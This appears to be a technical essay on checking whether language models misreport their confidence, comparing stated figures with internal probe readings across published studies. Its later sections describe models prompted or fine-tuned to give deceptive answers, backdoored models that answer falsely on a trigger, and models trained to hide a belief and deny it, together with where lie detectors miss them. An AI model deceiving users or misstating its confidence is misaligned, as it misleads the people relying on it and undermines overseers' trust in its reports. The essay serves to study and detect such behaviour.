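| Pressure from training | Higher in the tuned model than in the base model for the same answers | Often higher after tuning too, so the gap may not widen | Ranks about as well in both versions when retrained on each |

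## Whether the gap picks out false reports of confidence

If the chemist's 35-point gap is still unusually large after the auditor has checked for the ordinary causes, compound A may be the wrong answer, or the model may have stated 95% when its own computation supported less. The second could happen whichever compound binds more tightly. Researchers need an answer key to test whether gaps reveal wrong answers. An answer key doesn't contain the model's own estimate, which they need to test whether gaps reveal misreports.

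A probe that is better calibrated than a model's stated confidence points to a failure of self-report only if the probe measures an estimate that the model itself has. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes on a forecasting model gave a better-calibrated signal than the model's stated probabilities, and concluded that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". But calibration measures how well probabilities match outcomes, so better calibration alone doesn't show that the model had the probe's estimate.

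### Finding wrong answers

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, proposed that a model is especially likely to be wrong when its sampled answers disagree but are worded confidently. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of short factual questions. For each question, they sampled several answers, measured how much these differed in meaning (semantic entropy), and had another language model score how much doubt the answers expressed. They used both scores in a logistic regression to predict hallucinations, defined as wrong answers other than refusals.

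The table gives the AUROC of each signal. The last column compares the combination with the better of the two single signals.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Expressed doubt | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1, NQ-Open | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 | +0.007 |
| Llama-3.1, PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 | +0.045 |
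| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 | +0.015 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 | +0.037 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 | +0.019 |
| Qwen2.5, NQ-Open | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 | −0.002 |

The combination beat semantic entropy in all nine cases, by 0.055 on average. That comparison overstates the benefit of combining the two signals, because expressed doubt alone did about as well as semantic entropy. The average gain over the better single signal was only 0.018.

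Refusals also account for some of the success. Ji and colleagues counted a refusal as not hallucinated, and on PopQA Llama refused 43% of questions and Qwen 37%. A refusal expresses a lot of doubt, so a score for expressed doubt classifies these cases correctly without detecting anything that the user couldn't see.

The regression didn't use the gap itself either. It fitted

log-odds of hallucination = b + w₁ × semantic entropy + w₂ × expressed doubt

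and was free to choose both weights. It would measure a mismatch only if w₁ were positive and w₂ negative. If hedged answers are wrong more often, both weights could be positive, and the regression would then be adding up two signs of uncertainty. A higher AUROC is compatible with either.

Later evidence for combining the signals is weak. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 after the researchers corrected mistakes in the answer key, while agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Mixing the two in fixed proportions gave no statistically reliable benefit. One model made only nine errors and the other eight, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But in six of those 17 errors, every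 sample supported the wrong answer, so agreement could not help identify the error.

### Which signal catches which mistake

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted wrong answers by what happened when they reworded the question. They put factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings, and used three labels:

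- Semantic illusion: at least one version of the question gets a right answer.
- Confabulation: every version gets a wrong answer, always without any expressed doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty: no version gets a right answer, but at least one gets a hedge or "I don't know".

Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for arbitrary wrong answers, many of which Kim and colleagues would probably call semantic illusions.

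They then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, including the one from Ji and colleagues. Methods based on the model's wording were best at flagging expressed uncertainty and worst at flagging confabulations. Methods based on hidden states flagged confabulations more often than illusions. Of the uncertainty-based methods, those that compare samples were best at *correcting* illusions, probably because the right answer is sometimes among the samples.

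For persistent mistakes, the auditor should prefer a gap based on a probe to one based on sampling. This recommendation is tentative because each group contained only two to four methods, and one method belonged to both the wording group and the hidden-state group.

The mix of mistakes also depends on the prompt. Confabulations made up 36% of the wrong answers when all the instructions asked for an answer, but 4% when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know". Expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32% with that invitation. The seven uncertainty-based detectors missed about half of the remaining confabulations. A model that learns to admit doubt will therefore make fewer confident errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect.

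### Detecting a mistake without predicting its effect

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to one step in the model's earlier working with a wrong value, such as one ten times too large. They trained probes to tell whether the text contained such a mistake. They tested four small Qwen and Llama models, one of them both with and without reasoning.

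The best probes detected the planted mistakes with AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.997. They also detected kinds of mistake absent from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. But the same probes did about as well as chance at predicting whether a planted mistake would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.53. Stated confidence did not help either, because when Goel and colleagues asked for a score, the models answered with one of two extreme values, and the error rates for the two were indistinguishable.

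Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying, but it is weaker evidence of misreported confidence than that phrase suggests. Without reasoning, the models solved only 23 to 31% of the unaltered problems, and a planted mistake lowered that by 4 to 8 percentage points. A faithful confidence in the final answer should therefore fall by only a few points when the text contains a mistake. The probe's near-certainty is about whether the text contains a mistake, not whether the final answer is wrong, so subtracting one probability from the other would give a large but meaningless gap.

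The low accuracy also weakens the result on failures, because few final answers were right to begin with, and only those could change from right to wrong. The experiment is still a good warning about probes with impressive scores. An auditor needs to know what event a probe predicts and test the probe on that event.

### Confidence in deceptive answers

The experiments so far test for errors in answers or in the working. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, come closer to misreports. They gave Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash scenarios from three collections: 100 ethical choices, 300 situations with conflicting motives, and 334 items from MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to state falsehoods. Five system prompts asked for different things:

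- an answer, with no further instruction
- a correct answer, delivered persuasively
- a false answer, stated plainly
- a false answer that appears honest
- a false answer that appears honest, with the highest confidence the model can justify

In each response, the model also rated, on a ten-step scale, how likely its answer was to be correct (its *belief*) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (its *commitment*). Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read the reasoning and the answer and flagged attempts to mislead.

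When the prompt asked for a falsehood, average belief in the flagged answers stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. The lowest step on the scale counts as 0.05, so the ratings were mostly at or near the bottom. Asking for maximum certainty raised commitment in all nine combinations of model and collection but hardly changed belief. On the ethical choices, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

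Some responses were flagged as deceptive even though the prompt hadn't asked for a falsehood. In all eight comparisons for Qwen and GLM, commitment exceeded belief in these responses, by 0.03 to 0.31 on average. In the other responses, belief was higher.

Belief alone detected deceptive responses better than the difference between commitment and belief in all four comparisons, because including commitment only added noise. Low belief picked out Qwen's deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.884 on the situations with conflicting motives and 0.864 on MASK. For GLM, the AUROCs were 0.716 and 0.825.

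Both ratings are the model's statements rather than internal readings, so none of this tests for false confidence reports. The low belief ratings also seem to have been fairly honest. If the chemist's model deceptively recommended compound A and gave its belief as 5%, the chemist could catch the deception by reading the number. The auditor's gap might be close to zero, because the confidence report would be accurate and only the recommendation would be false.

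In a supplementary analysis, Asad and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities and found that neither was consistently higher. They averaged the token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning, so the result is only a crude measure of confidence in the answer.

They also tested models that Kretschmar and colleagues had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. In one of the two, belief, commitment and token probability were all near chance at separating triggered false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.56. The ratings can't show whether the training changed what the model treats as true, which would make its high rating an honest mistake, or taught it to give false answers in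 the same way as true ones.

### The direct test is missing

To test whether a gap reveals misreports, researchers would have to make a model misstate its confidence on purpose while tracking an internal measure of that confidence. A limited search found no experiment that does this, though three studies include parts of it.

Zhang and colleagues varied the tone of the prompt, but no prompt told a model to overstate its confidence. They tried praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. All of these raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Asking the model to make its confidence match its token probabilities had no significant effect on stated confidence or the correlation.

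*Resisting Correction* (2026) ordered models to report particular figures, using prompts of the form "You MUST report X%". It recorded token probabilities before giving the order, so the order couldn't have changed them. In the 3-billion-parameter base model, those probabilities were almost unrelated to correctness (a correlation of 0.035 over 2,000 samples), so a gap between them and the reported figure would be weak evidence of a false report.

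Asad and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices. Commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.1 on two other collections, with almost no change in reported belief. None of the training examples mentioned confidence, so the training again didn't target the stated chance of being right, which is the figure the chemist's auditor wants to check.

A direct test could work as follows.

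1. Train a probe on answers to labeled questions under a neutral prompt, then freeze it.
2. Take a new set of questions and keep the model's answer to each one fixed. Before the question, add an instruction to overstate confidence, an instruction to understate it, or an unrelated sentence of similar length.
3. Record the stated confidence and the probe's reading in each case.
4. Add a condition in which the model receives good evidence for its answer. Its stated confidence and the reading should then both rise.
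5. Repeat the test on models trained to overstate their confidence on certain topics, with no instruction in the prompt.
6. Measure how well the gap separates the altered reports from the neutral ones, and compare it with a detector that uses the stated figure alone.

Comparing the gap with a detector that flags every high stated confidence is essential. Overstated figures are high, so this detector will catch many of them without using the model's internal confidence. If the gap does no better, the probe hasn't improved detection.

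### Why such detectors are hard to evaluate

An auditor testing a detector for models that overstate their confidence in order to mislead needs examples in which everyone agrees that a model had that aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody has enough such examples.

Models can state the same confidence for very different reasons. One model might state 95% whatever the question, or because the components found by Zhao and colleagues push up its stated confidence. Another might state 95% because it has learned to give higher figures to anxious users, without any idea of what they believe. A third might state 95% because of what the user will then believe, and only this model resembles a poker player who is bluffing.

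Researchers can try to tell whether a model inflates its stated confidence out of habit or as a strategy by changing the situation. If the model still inflates the figure after being told that nobody will read it, habit is the better explanation. Labeling each behavior this way is a lot of work because it takes a series of experiments.

A model instructed to deceive may not be lying. If it is told to play a dishonest salesman, it may just be playing a part. Prompts can also alter a model's beliefs, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere in the new context.

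A misreport, as defined here, doesn't require intent, so an auditor who looks only for misreports avoids the dispute about intent. But the auditor then needs a label for the model's own estimate, which usually comes from an internal reading. Testing a reading against labels that come from the same reading would be circular.

Research on lies about facts has the same problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that showing a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection. As a partial solution, they trained 13 models that reveal the hidden belief in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. One type, for instance, treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

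They tested four detectors on these models and on models that were only prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

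The fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. It had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

The training doesn't explain all of the decline. The first and third detectors also did badly when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, so this kind of lie was hard for them even without the training. The probe on "did you lie?" still scored 0.85 with the prompted model, so training seems to have hurt that one. The cut-offs were also part of the problem. On trained lies, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but a cut-off set on ordinary text no longer separated them.

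None of these detectors measures confidence, but their results suggest that a gap that catches overstatement a model was instructed to produce could miss overstatement it learned in training. The auditor mostly wants to catch the learned kind, but instructed cases are the easiest to produce and label.

### What a flag is worth when misreports are rare

Suppose the auditor has learned from a direct test how often a large gap appears in misreports and in ordinary answers. The auditor flags any answer with a gap above some cut-off, and so flags 90% of misreports and 60% of ordinary answers. Misreports make up 5% of all answers. These figures are invented.

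| Among 1,000 answers | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreports | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ordinary answers | 570 | 380 | 950 |
| Total | 615 | 385 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 615 flagged answers (about 7%) are misreports. The auditor would have put the chance at 5% before seeing the flag, so the flag adds very little. The absence of a flag is more useful, since only five of the 385 unflagged answers (1.3%) are misreports.

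Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few misreports. If the flag caught every misreport but still fired on 60% of ordinary answers, only 8% of the answers it flagged would be misreports. If it caught 90% of misreports and fired on 5% of ordinary answers, almost half would be.

A false-alarm rate of 60% is high but plausible, given how common large gaps are in ordinary models. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty 80% of the time when it gave a number and 14% when it used words. Ji and colleagues found that semantic entropy and expressed doubt fell on opposite sides of their cut-offs, in either direction, on 22 to 51% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 8 to 22% for the 70B version, so a flag may be more informative on larger models.

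The example also depends on what counts as a misreport. If the auditor counts figures the model gives out of habit, such as the near-maximum ones in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, misreports are common and the flag will often be right. But it will mostly pick out a habit the auditor could have found by reading a list of the model's stated figures. The 5% makes more sense under a narrower definition, such as one that counts only figures the model raises when it has a reason to sound sure.

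False-alarm rates are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the cut-off. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of deceptive responses.

### Comparing gaps between conditions

The auditor can avoid many of these false alarms by asking a different question: does the gap grow when the model has a reason to sound sure? The auditor gives the model the same questions with and without an incentive, such as a statement that the client will only pay for confident advice. If s is the stated confidence and c the internal reading, with 1 for the incentive and 0 for its absence, the change in the gap is

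(s₁ − c₁) − (s₀ − c₀) = (s₁ − s₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

If the probe reads 20 points too low on a question both with and without the incentive, the error cancels when the two conditions are compared. A model's habit of overstating its confidence by 20 points on every question also cancels. The auditor can therefore use an imperfectly calibrated probe, as long as its errors stay the same when the incentive is added.

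Suppose the incentive causes all the misreports in the invented example. The auditor flags 600 of 1,000 answers without the incentive and 615 with it. A difference of 15 could easily be chance if the two sets of answers came from different questions. Comparing the size of the gap on the same questions, with and without the incentive, is much more sensitive. If the incentive raises stated confidence by 30 points on 5% of answers, the average gap grows by 1.5 points. If the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the standard error for 1,000 questions is 10 / √1,000, or about 0.3 points. The increase is then nearly five standard errors, though the auditor still can't tell which 50 answers caused it.

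Any added text can shift confidence, so the neutral condition needs added text as well. On the 0-to-10 scale used by Zhang and colleagues, praise raised the average rating by 0.38, but irrelevant remarks raised it by 0.23. More than half of the apparent effect of praise could therefore come from the extra sentence in the prompt. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) also found that reasoning models gave the same partial solutions higher confidence on average when the problem appeared with extra context than without it.

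The incentive can also change the model's answer, and then the two gaps concern different claims. The auditor should compare only questions on which the answer stays the same, or supply the same answer in both conditions. The probe's reading may shift too. Tran found that one probe's reading rose when the model repeated its answer, so both conditions should have the same number of turns.

The probe's usefulness depends on where the incentive appears in the prompt. If the incentive comes after the answer, it can't affect the hidden state that the probe reads at the end of the answer. The reading is then identical in both conditions and drops out of the formula, so the auditor could compare the stated figures without a probe. If the incentive comes before the question, the reading can change, and the auditor can use it to look for a change in the model's estimate.

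| With the incentive | Likely explanations |
| --- | --- |
| Stated confidence rises, reading doesn't | The report responded to the incentive |
| Both rise by about the same amount | The model's estimate rose, or the added text shifted both figures |
| Stated confidence doesn't rise, reading falls | The added text shifted the probe, or the model became less sure and its report didn't follow |
| Neither changes | The incentive had no effect, or stated confidence was already at its ceiling |

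The ceiling is a practical problem because many models already state 95% confidence or more. An incentive to sound *unsure*, such as a penalty for overconfidence, leaves the stated figure more room to move. Even then, a model that overstates its confidence equally in both conditions will pass the check.

Comparing the model's stated confidence across two prompts needs no answer key, and it can support a conclusion that a single gap can't. Suppose the chemist's model states 95% confidence in compound A when the prompt mentions the client and 70% when it contains an unrelated sentence of the same length instead, and repeated runs give the same result. If the model's internal confidence is the same in both cases, at least one of the stated figures is a misreport. The auditor still doesn't know which one, because an incentive to sound sure could have raised a figure that would otherwise have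 been too low.

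## Running the check on questions whose answers are not yet known

Forecasts suit this check because nobody knows the answer when the model states its confidence, but people learn it later. An auditor can record the stated confidence and a probe's reading today, then see in a few months which was closer to the truth.

### A probe on a forecasting model

Researchers at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and Eternis, which builds forecasting models, made this comparison in July 2026 for *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that Eternis trained further on forecasting. Each prompt asked about a news event, such as which court would hold a hearing, and usually included five news articles. The model reasoned, gave a short answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. The prompt included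 notice that the response would be scored using a rule based on the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The events had already happened, so the researchers could check the answers immediately.

They trained probes on roughly 50,000 questions, with one marked answer for each. Instead of reading a single token, these probes combined the hidden states of the prompt and the reasoning. One kind took a plain average over tokens, and another learned which tokens to weight more heavily. The third kind, the covariance probe, computed

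(1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

where X has a row for each of the N tokens, and L and R are learned matrices that shrink each hidden state to 64 numbers. The result describes how features vary together across the text. The researchers settled on a covariance probe at layer 21 of 36, read late in the reasoning. They seem to have picked it using the same test questions, which probably flatters it slightly.

| Model and questions | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
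| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eternis 8B, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Eternis 8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 | Not given | Not given |
| Eternis 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 | Not given | 0.587 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

On the main test, the probe had less than half the calibration error of stated confidence, but it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gap in calibration therefore comes mainly from the scale of the stated figures. These were about right below 50% but too high above it. Answers given 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and answers given 75% were right 44% of the time. A lookup table that turned 93 into 70 and 75 into 44 would remove much of the error. Building one requires past forecasts already marked right or wrong, but no access to the model's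 internals.

The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on thousands of marked answers and the stated confidence was not. The study doesn't report how well stated confidence does on forecasts after it is recalibrated with the same labels. Two scores with equal AUROC can still make different mistakes, so the probe may contain information that the stated confidence lacks, but these results don't establish that it does.

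### Hard questions or doubtful answers?

A probe that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. Such a probe can only separate easy questions from hard ones, yet the later probe did no better overall.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why an ordinary AUROC can't separate these two abilities. Some of the pairs of right and wrong answers it compares come from the same question:

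AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

where λ is the share of pairs from the same question. In the forecasting test, with 302 questions answered ten times each, that share is below 1%. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts success on maths problems from the first few tokens of reasoning. At the fourth token, its overall AUROC was 0.849, but within problems it was 0.496, which is chance.

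A reading that reflects only a question's difficulty can't help a user choose between two conflicting answers to that question, even if the reading is well calibrated.

The forecasting probe may also be detecting whether the articles contain a strong candidate answer. The model was right 86 to 94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer and 26 to 33% of the time otherwise, so a probe could do well by using this cue. The cue may be rarer for events further in the future.

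### Other news sources, other models and maths

The probe stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from Sky Sports and Al Jazeera. But its calibration error on the Al Jazeera questions was three times as large as on the main test, and larger than the error of stated confidence on the main test. An auditor who didn't know the outcomes would have seen only the gap between the probe and stated confidence, and couldn't have told from it that the probe had become less reliable.

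The two GLM models, made by Zhipu AI, are better evidence that a probe can add information, because their probes had clearly higher AUROCs than their stated confidence. Leakage could have inflated this advantage, since the models often wrote a draft answer or a probability in their reasoning, where the probe could detect it. Without those cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had an advantage of 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149), but the advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 0.099 to 0.055, with an interval that included zero.

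The researchers also trained probes on 3,999 problems from a standard maths set and tested them on 580 attempts at harder competition problems. They compared the probes with methods based on token probabilities. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe beat the best of these methods on both AUROC (0.894 against 0.752) and ECE (0.083 against 0.270).

They then trained a second version of Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence. The probe still ranked its answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865, but lost its advantage in calibration once stated confidence was also recalibrated with labels. Stated confidence then had an ECE of 0.125, against the probe's 0.143. The study's table gives the difference as 0.040, which also favours stated confidence but doesn't match those two figures.

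### What the "lie detector" detects

In the same study, which describes its probes as lie detectors, the researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt, 1,303 times in all, and compared the new forecast with the original. The stated probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would between repeated runs of the same prompt. In those 107 cases, the probe's reading still shifted by 6.5 points on average, and it moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time.

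This tests the reasoning text. The researchers used the stated probability to measure how far the forecast had moved, so the probe succeeds when it agrees with the stated probability. Suppose removing an article lowers the stated probability from 70% to 55% and the probe's reading from 58% to 45%, while the reasoning stays the same. The reasoning omits something that affected the forecast, but the gap between stated and internal confidence has barely changed, from 12 points to 10. If the model misreported its probability, the probe's reading would fall while the stated probability stayed at 70%, but the study doesn't count such cases.

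Even as a test of reasoning, the 23% figure is uncertain. Each stated probability was an average over three runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of about 8, so many 5-point shifts could be chance. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, and rewriting one sentence in a long text barely changes that overlap. When they inserted a misleading article instead, the model followed it without mentioning it on only 12 of 489 questions, and followed and cited it on 81%.

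### When no answer will arrive

Many questions never get an answer, or get one that no human can grade. For these, the auditor has to rely on a probe trained and calibrated on other, labeled questions. This works only if a reading of 60% means the same thing on both sets of questions.

A change in difficulty alone can break this. Suppose the model gets half of the labeled questions right, and the hidden states of right answers, and of wrong ones, look the same on the target questions as on the labeled ones. Then

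target odds = odds from the reading × (target accuracy odds / labeled accuracy odds)

A reading of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the model gets only 20% of the target questions right, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. If it gets 80% right, they rise to 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of 86%. The chemist's 35-point gap should have been 68 points in the first case and 9 in the second. The auditor can't tell which case applies.

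In experiments, a model's accuracy can differ greatly between training and test questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained models to state a probe's estimates on questions they got right about 70% of the time, then tested them on questions they got right about 7% of the time. Calibration improved but remained imperfect. Rescaling alone halved the calibration error on familiar kinds of question but left it unchanged on unfamiliar ones.

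### From easy questions to hard ones

Early results from training on easy questions and testing on hard ones were encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that easy examples helped Llama-2-70B nearly as much as hard ones on school science questions, though it measured the model's answers, not its confidence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts where the model answered truthfully, and tested them on the hardest quarter, in prompts that triggered errors. On average, the best method recovered 75% of the difference in AUROC between untruthful and truthful behavior, but it recovered only 40% on science questions.

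Probes trained on easy questions transfer much less well to hard ones when the hard ones require a different kind of reasoning. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. With two cities, the model can check each one separately without counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained information that the first probe missed. In arithmetic, probes trained on problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three.

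These probes read the model's state on statements it had only been shown, whereas the competition-maths probes, which transferred well, read its state after it had worked through the problem. That may be why the maths probes did better, and it is a reason, when the target questions are hard, to probe the model after it has reasoned through them.

### From one subject to another

A probe trained on one subject also may not work reliably on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one set of factual questions worked on other factual sets, but probes for most pairs of tasks had nearly unrelated directions. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on trivia questions transferred better than the alternatives to every other set except school maths.

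In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on common misconceptions did worse than chance on a set of hallucinated answers, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe trained on that set reached 0.99. An auditor using the misconception-trained probes would tend to see large gaps between stated and internal confidence on right answers and small gaps on wrong ones.

Training on several subjects helps. In the same study, training on three question sets raised AUROC on a fourth by 23 to 42 points in the three models whose results were reported separately. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that a probe trained on all its domains did well on each, but an auditor can't train on the unlabeled domain.

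In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a probe from relying on clues such as an answer's length or style. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so style alone couldn't predict the label. On Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.769 on trivia to 0.541 on questions about obscure subjects, while the new probe's fell from 0.759 to 0.653. The new probe did better in five of six transfers. It also read a different token, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

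In that study, models also often asked for clarification on the obscure questions, and the marking scheme counted this as a wrong answer. "Wrong" therefore in effect meant something different in the two question sets, which can make a probe look miscalibrated even when nothing in the model has changed.

### Learning what markers would accept

If people mark the training answers, the same label stands for both "correct" and "a marker would accept this". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would conclude. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

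They prove that training can't rule out the second outcome if it doesn't select among models that perform equally well in training and the evaluator would make mistakes outside training. If the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every fully capable model ends up predicting the evaluator. The theorems cover models trained on feedback, not probes, but a probe fitted to the same labels has the same ambiguity.

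A persuasive wrong answer can also make both the stated confidence and the internal reading too high. For example, if a model gave a wrong answer about protein binding that would persuade any chemist, both figures could be high, with almost no gap between them.

Dropping human labels doesn't solve this. When Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method they tested tracked political leaning instead. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed when nobody has labels. However, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports 80% accuracy without labels on a task where it estimates human accuracy at 60%, which matches training on the true answers. So a method can outperform humans without labels, but the researchers needed the true answers to find that out.

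### A procedure for questions without answers

1. Build a nearby labeled set. Use the real prompt and the same type of question, with answers that became known after the model's training. For the chemist, these could be recent binding measurements. Prefer measurements to human verdicts, and include wrong answers that experts found convincing. Take the questions from several sources, and keep at least one whole source, ideally the hardest, out of the probe's training.
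2. Fit two rivals to the probe on the same labels: recalibrated stated confidence, and a predictor that sees only the question.
3. Start a delayed-answer set. Choose questions like the target ones that will resolve within months, and store the answer, the stated confidence and the reading before any outcome is known. Mark the whole set on a fixed date. If the question is whether something will happen by December, an early resolution is always a yes, so marking answers as they arrive would bias the results.
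4. Test for a shift. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers a model for this. It collects the probe outputs from every layer into a list x and computes the distance √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)], where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those lists on trusted, easy questions. This distance separated untruthful contexts from truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Compare the relation between readings too, since *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) suggests that the link between token probability and sampling agreement changes across datasets.
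5. Check the stated figures against one another. If the model gives 95% to "A binds more tightly than B" and 95% to "B binds more tightly than C", it must give at least 90% to "A binds more tightly than C". Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that violations of such rules correlate with the Brier scores that forecasts later receive.

Passing the shift test isn't enough to trust the probe, because the hidden states for target answers can look ordinary even though their relation to correctness has changed. This can happen with a wrong answer that would fool every marker. Failing the test doesn't prove that the probe's reading is bad, because hard questions may look unusual even when the probe still works on them.

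The auditor also needs a rule for withholding judgement, fixed before looking at the target questions. Let G be the average gap on a group of target answers. Let E be the furthest that the probe's average fell below actual accuracy on any held-out source or on the delayed set, among answers with similar readings. Let m be a margin for chance. If the probe is no further off on the target questions, the model overstates its confidence on that group by at least

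G − E − m

With 200 independent answers and an accuracy near 60%, two standard errors are about 7 points. If the gap is 35 points and the worst error is 14, subtracting that error and the 7 points from the gap would support an average overstatement of at least 14 points. Forecasts that depend on the same event aren't independent, so they need a larger margin.

| What the auditor finds | What the auditor can report |
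| --- | --- |
| The target questions look unlike every labeled source | No judgement |
| G is no larger than E + m | No judgement |
| Only human markers supplied labels, and the target questions are beyond them | No judgement, and a small gap is no reassurance |
| The question-only predictor does as well as the probe | At most, that the model is overconfident on questions of this type |
| Recalibrated stated confidence does as well as the probe | A fault of scale, with no evidence of hidden knowledge |
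| G exceeds E + m on familiar-looking questions, and the delayed answers agree | An average overstatement of at least G − E − m for the group |

If the chemist's laboratory measures other pairs of compounds every month, the auditor can fill in most of this table within a year. If nobody can measure binding to this kind of protein, the auditor has no delayed answers and no nearby measurements, and should withhold judgement on the 35-point gap.

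## Correcting stated confidence from the internal reading

An auditor who can't grade the chemist's question can still test whether the probe's readings are useful for correcting stated confidence, using other questions that have known answers and weren't part of the probe's training. The auditor moves the model's stated confidence on each question towards the probe's reading and checks whether the new figures are more accurate. If they are, the gap between the stated confidence and the reading contained information about the model's errors on those questions.

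Let s be the stated confidence, c the reading, and y 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Moving a fraction t of the way from s to c changes the Brier score by

t² × mean of (s − c)² − 2t × mean of (s − c)(s − y)

so a small move helps whenever the mean of (s − c)(s − y) is positive. That mean has two parts:

average gap × average overconfidence + covariance of (s − c) and (s − y)

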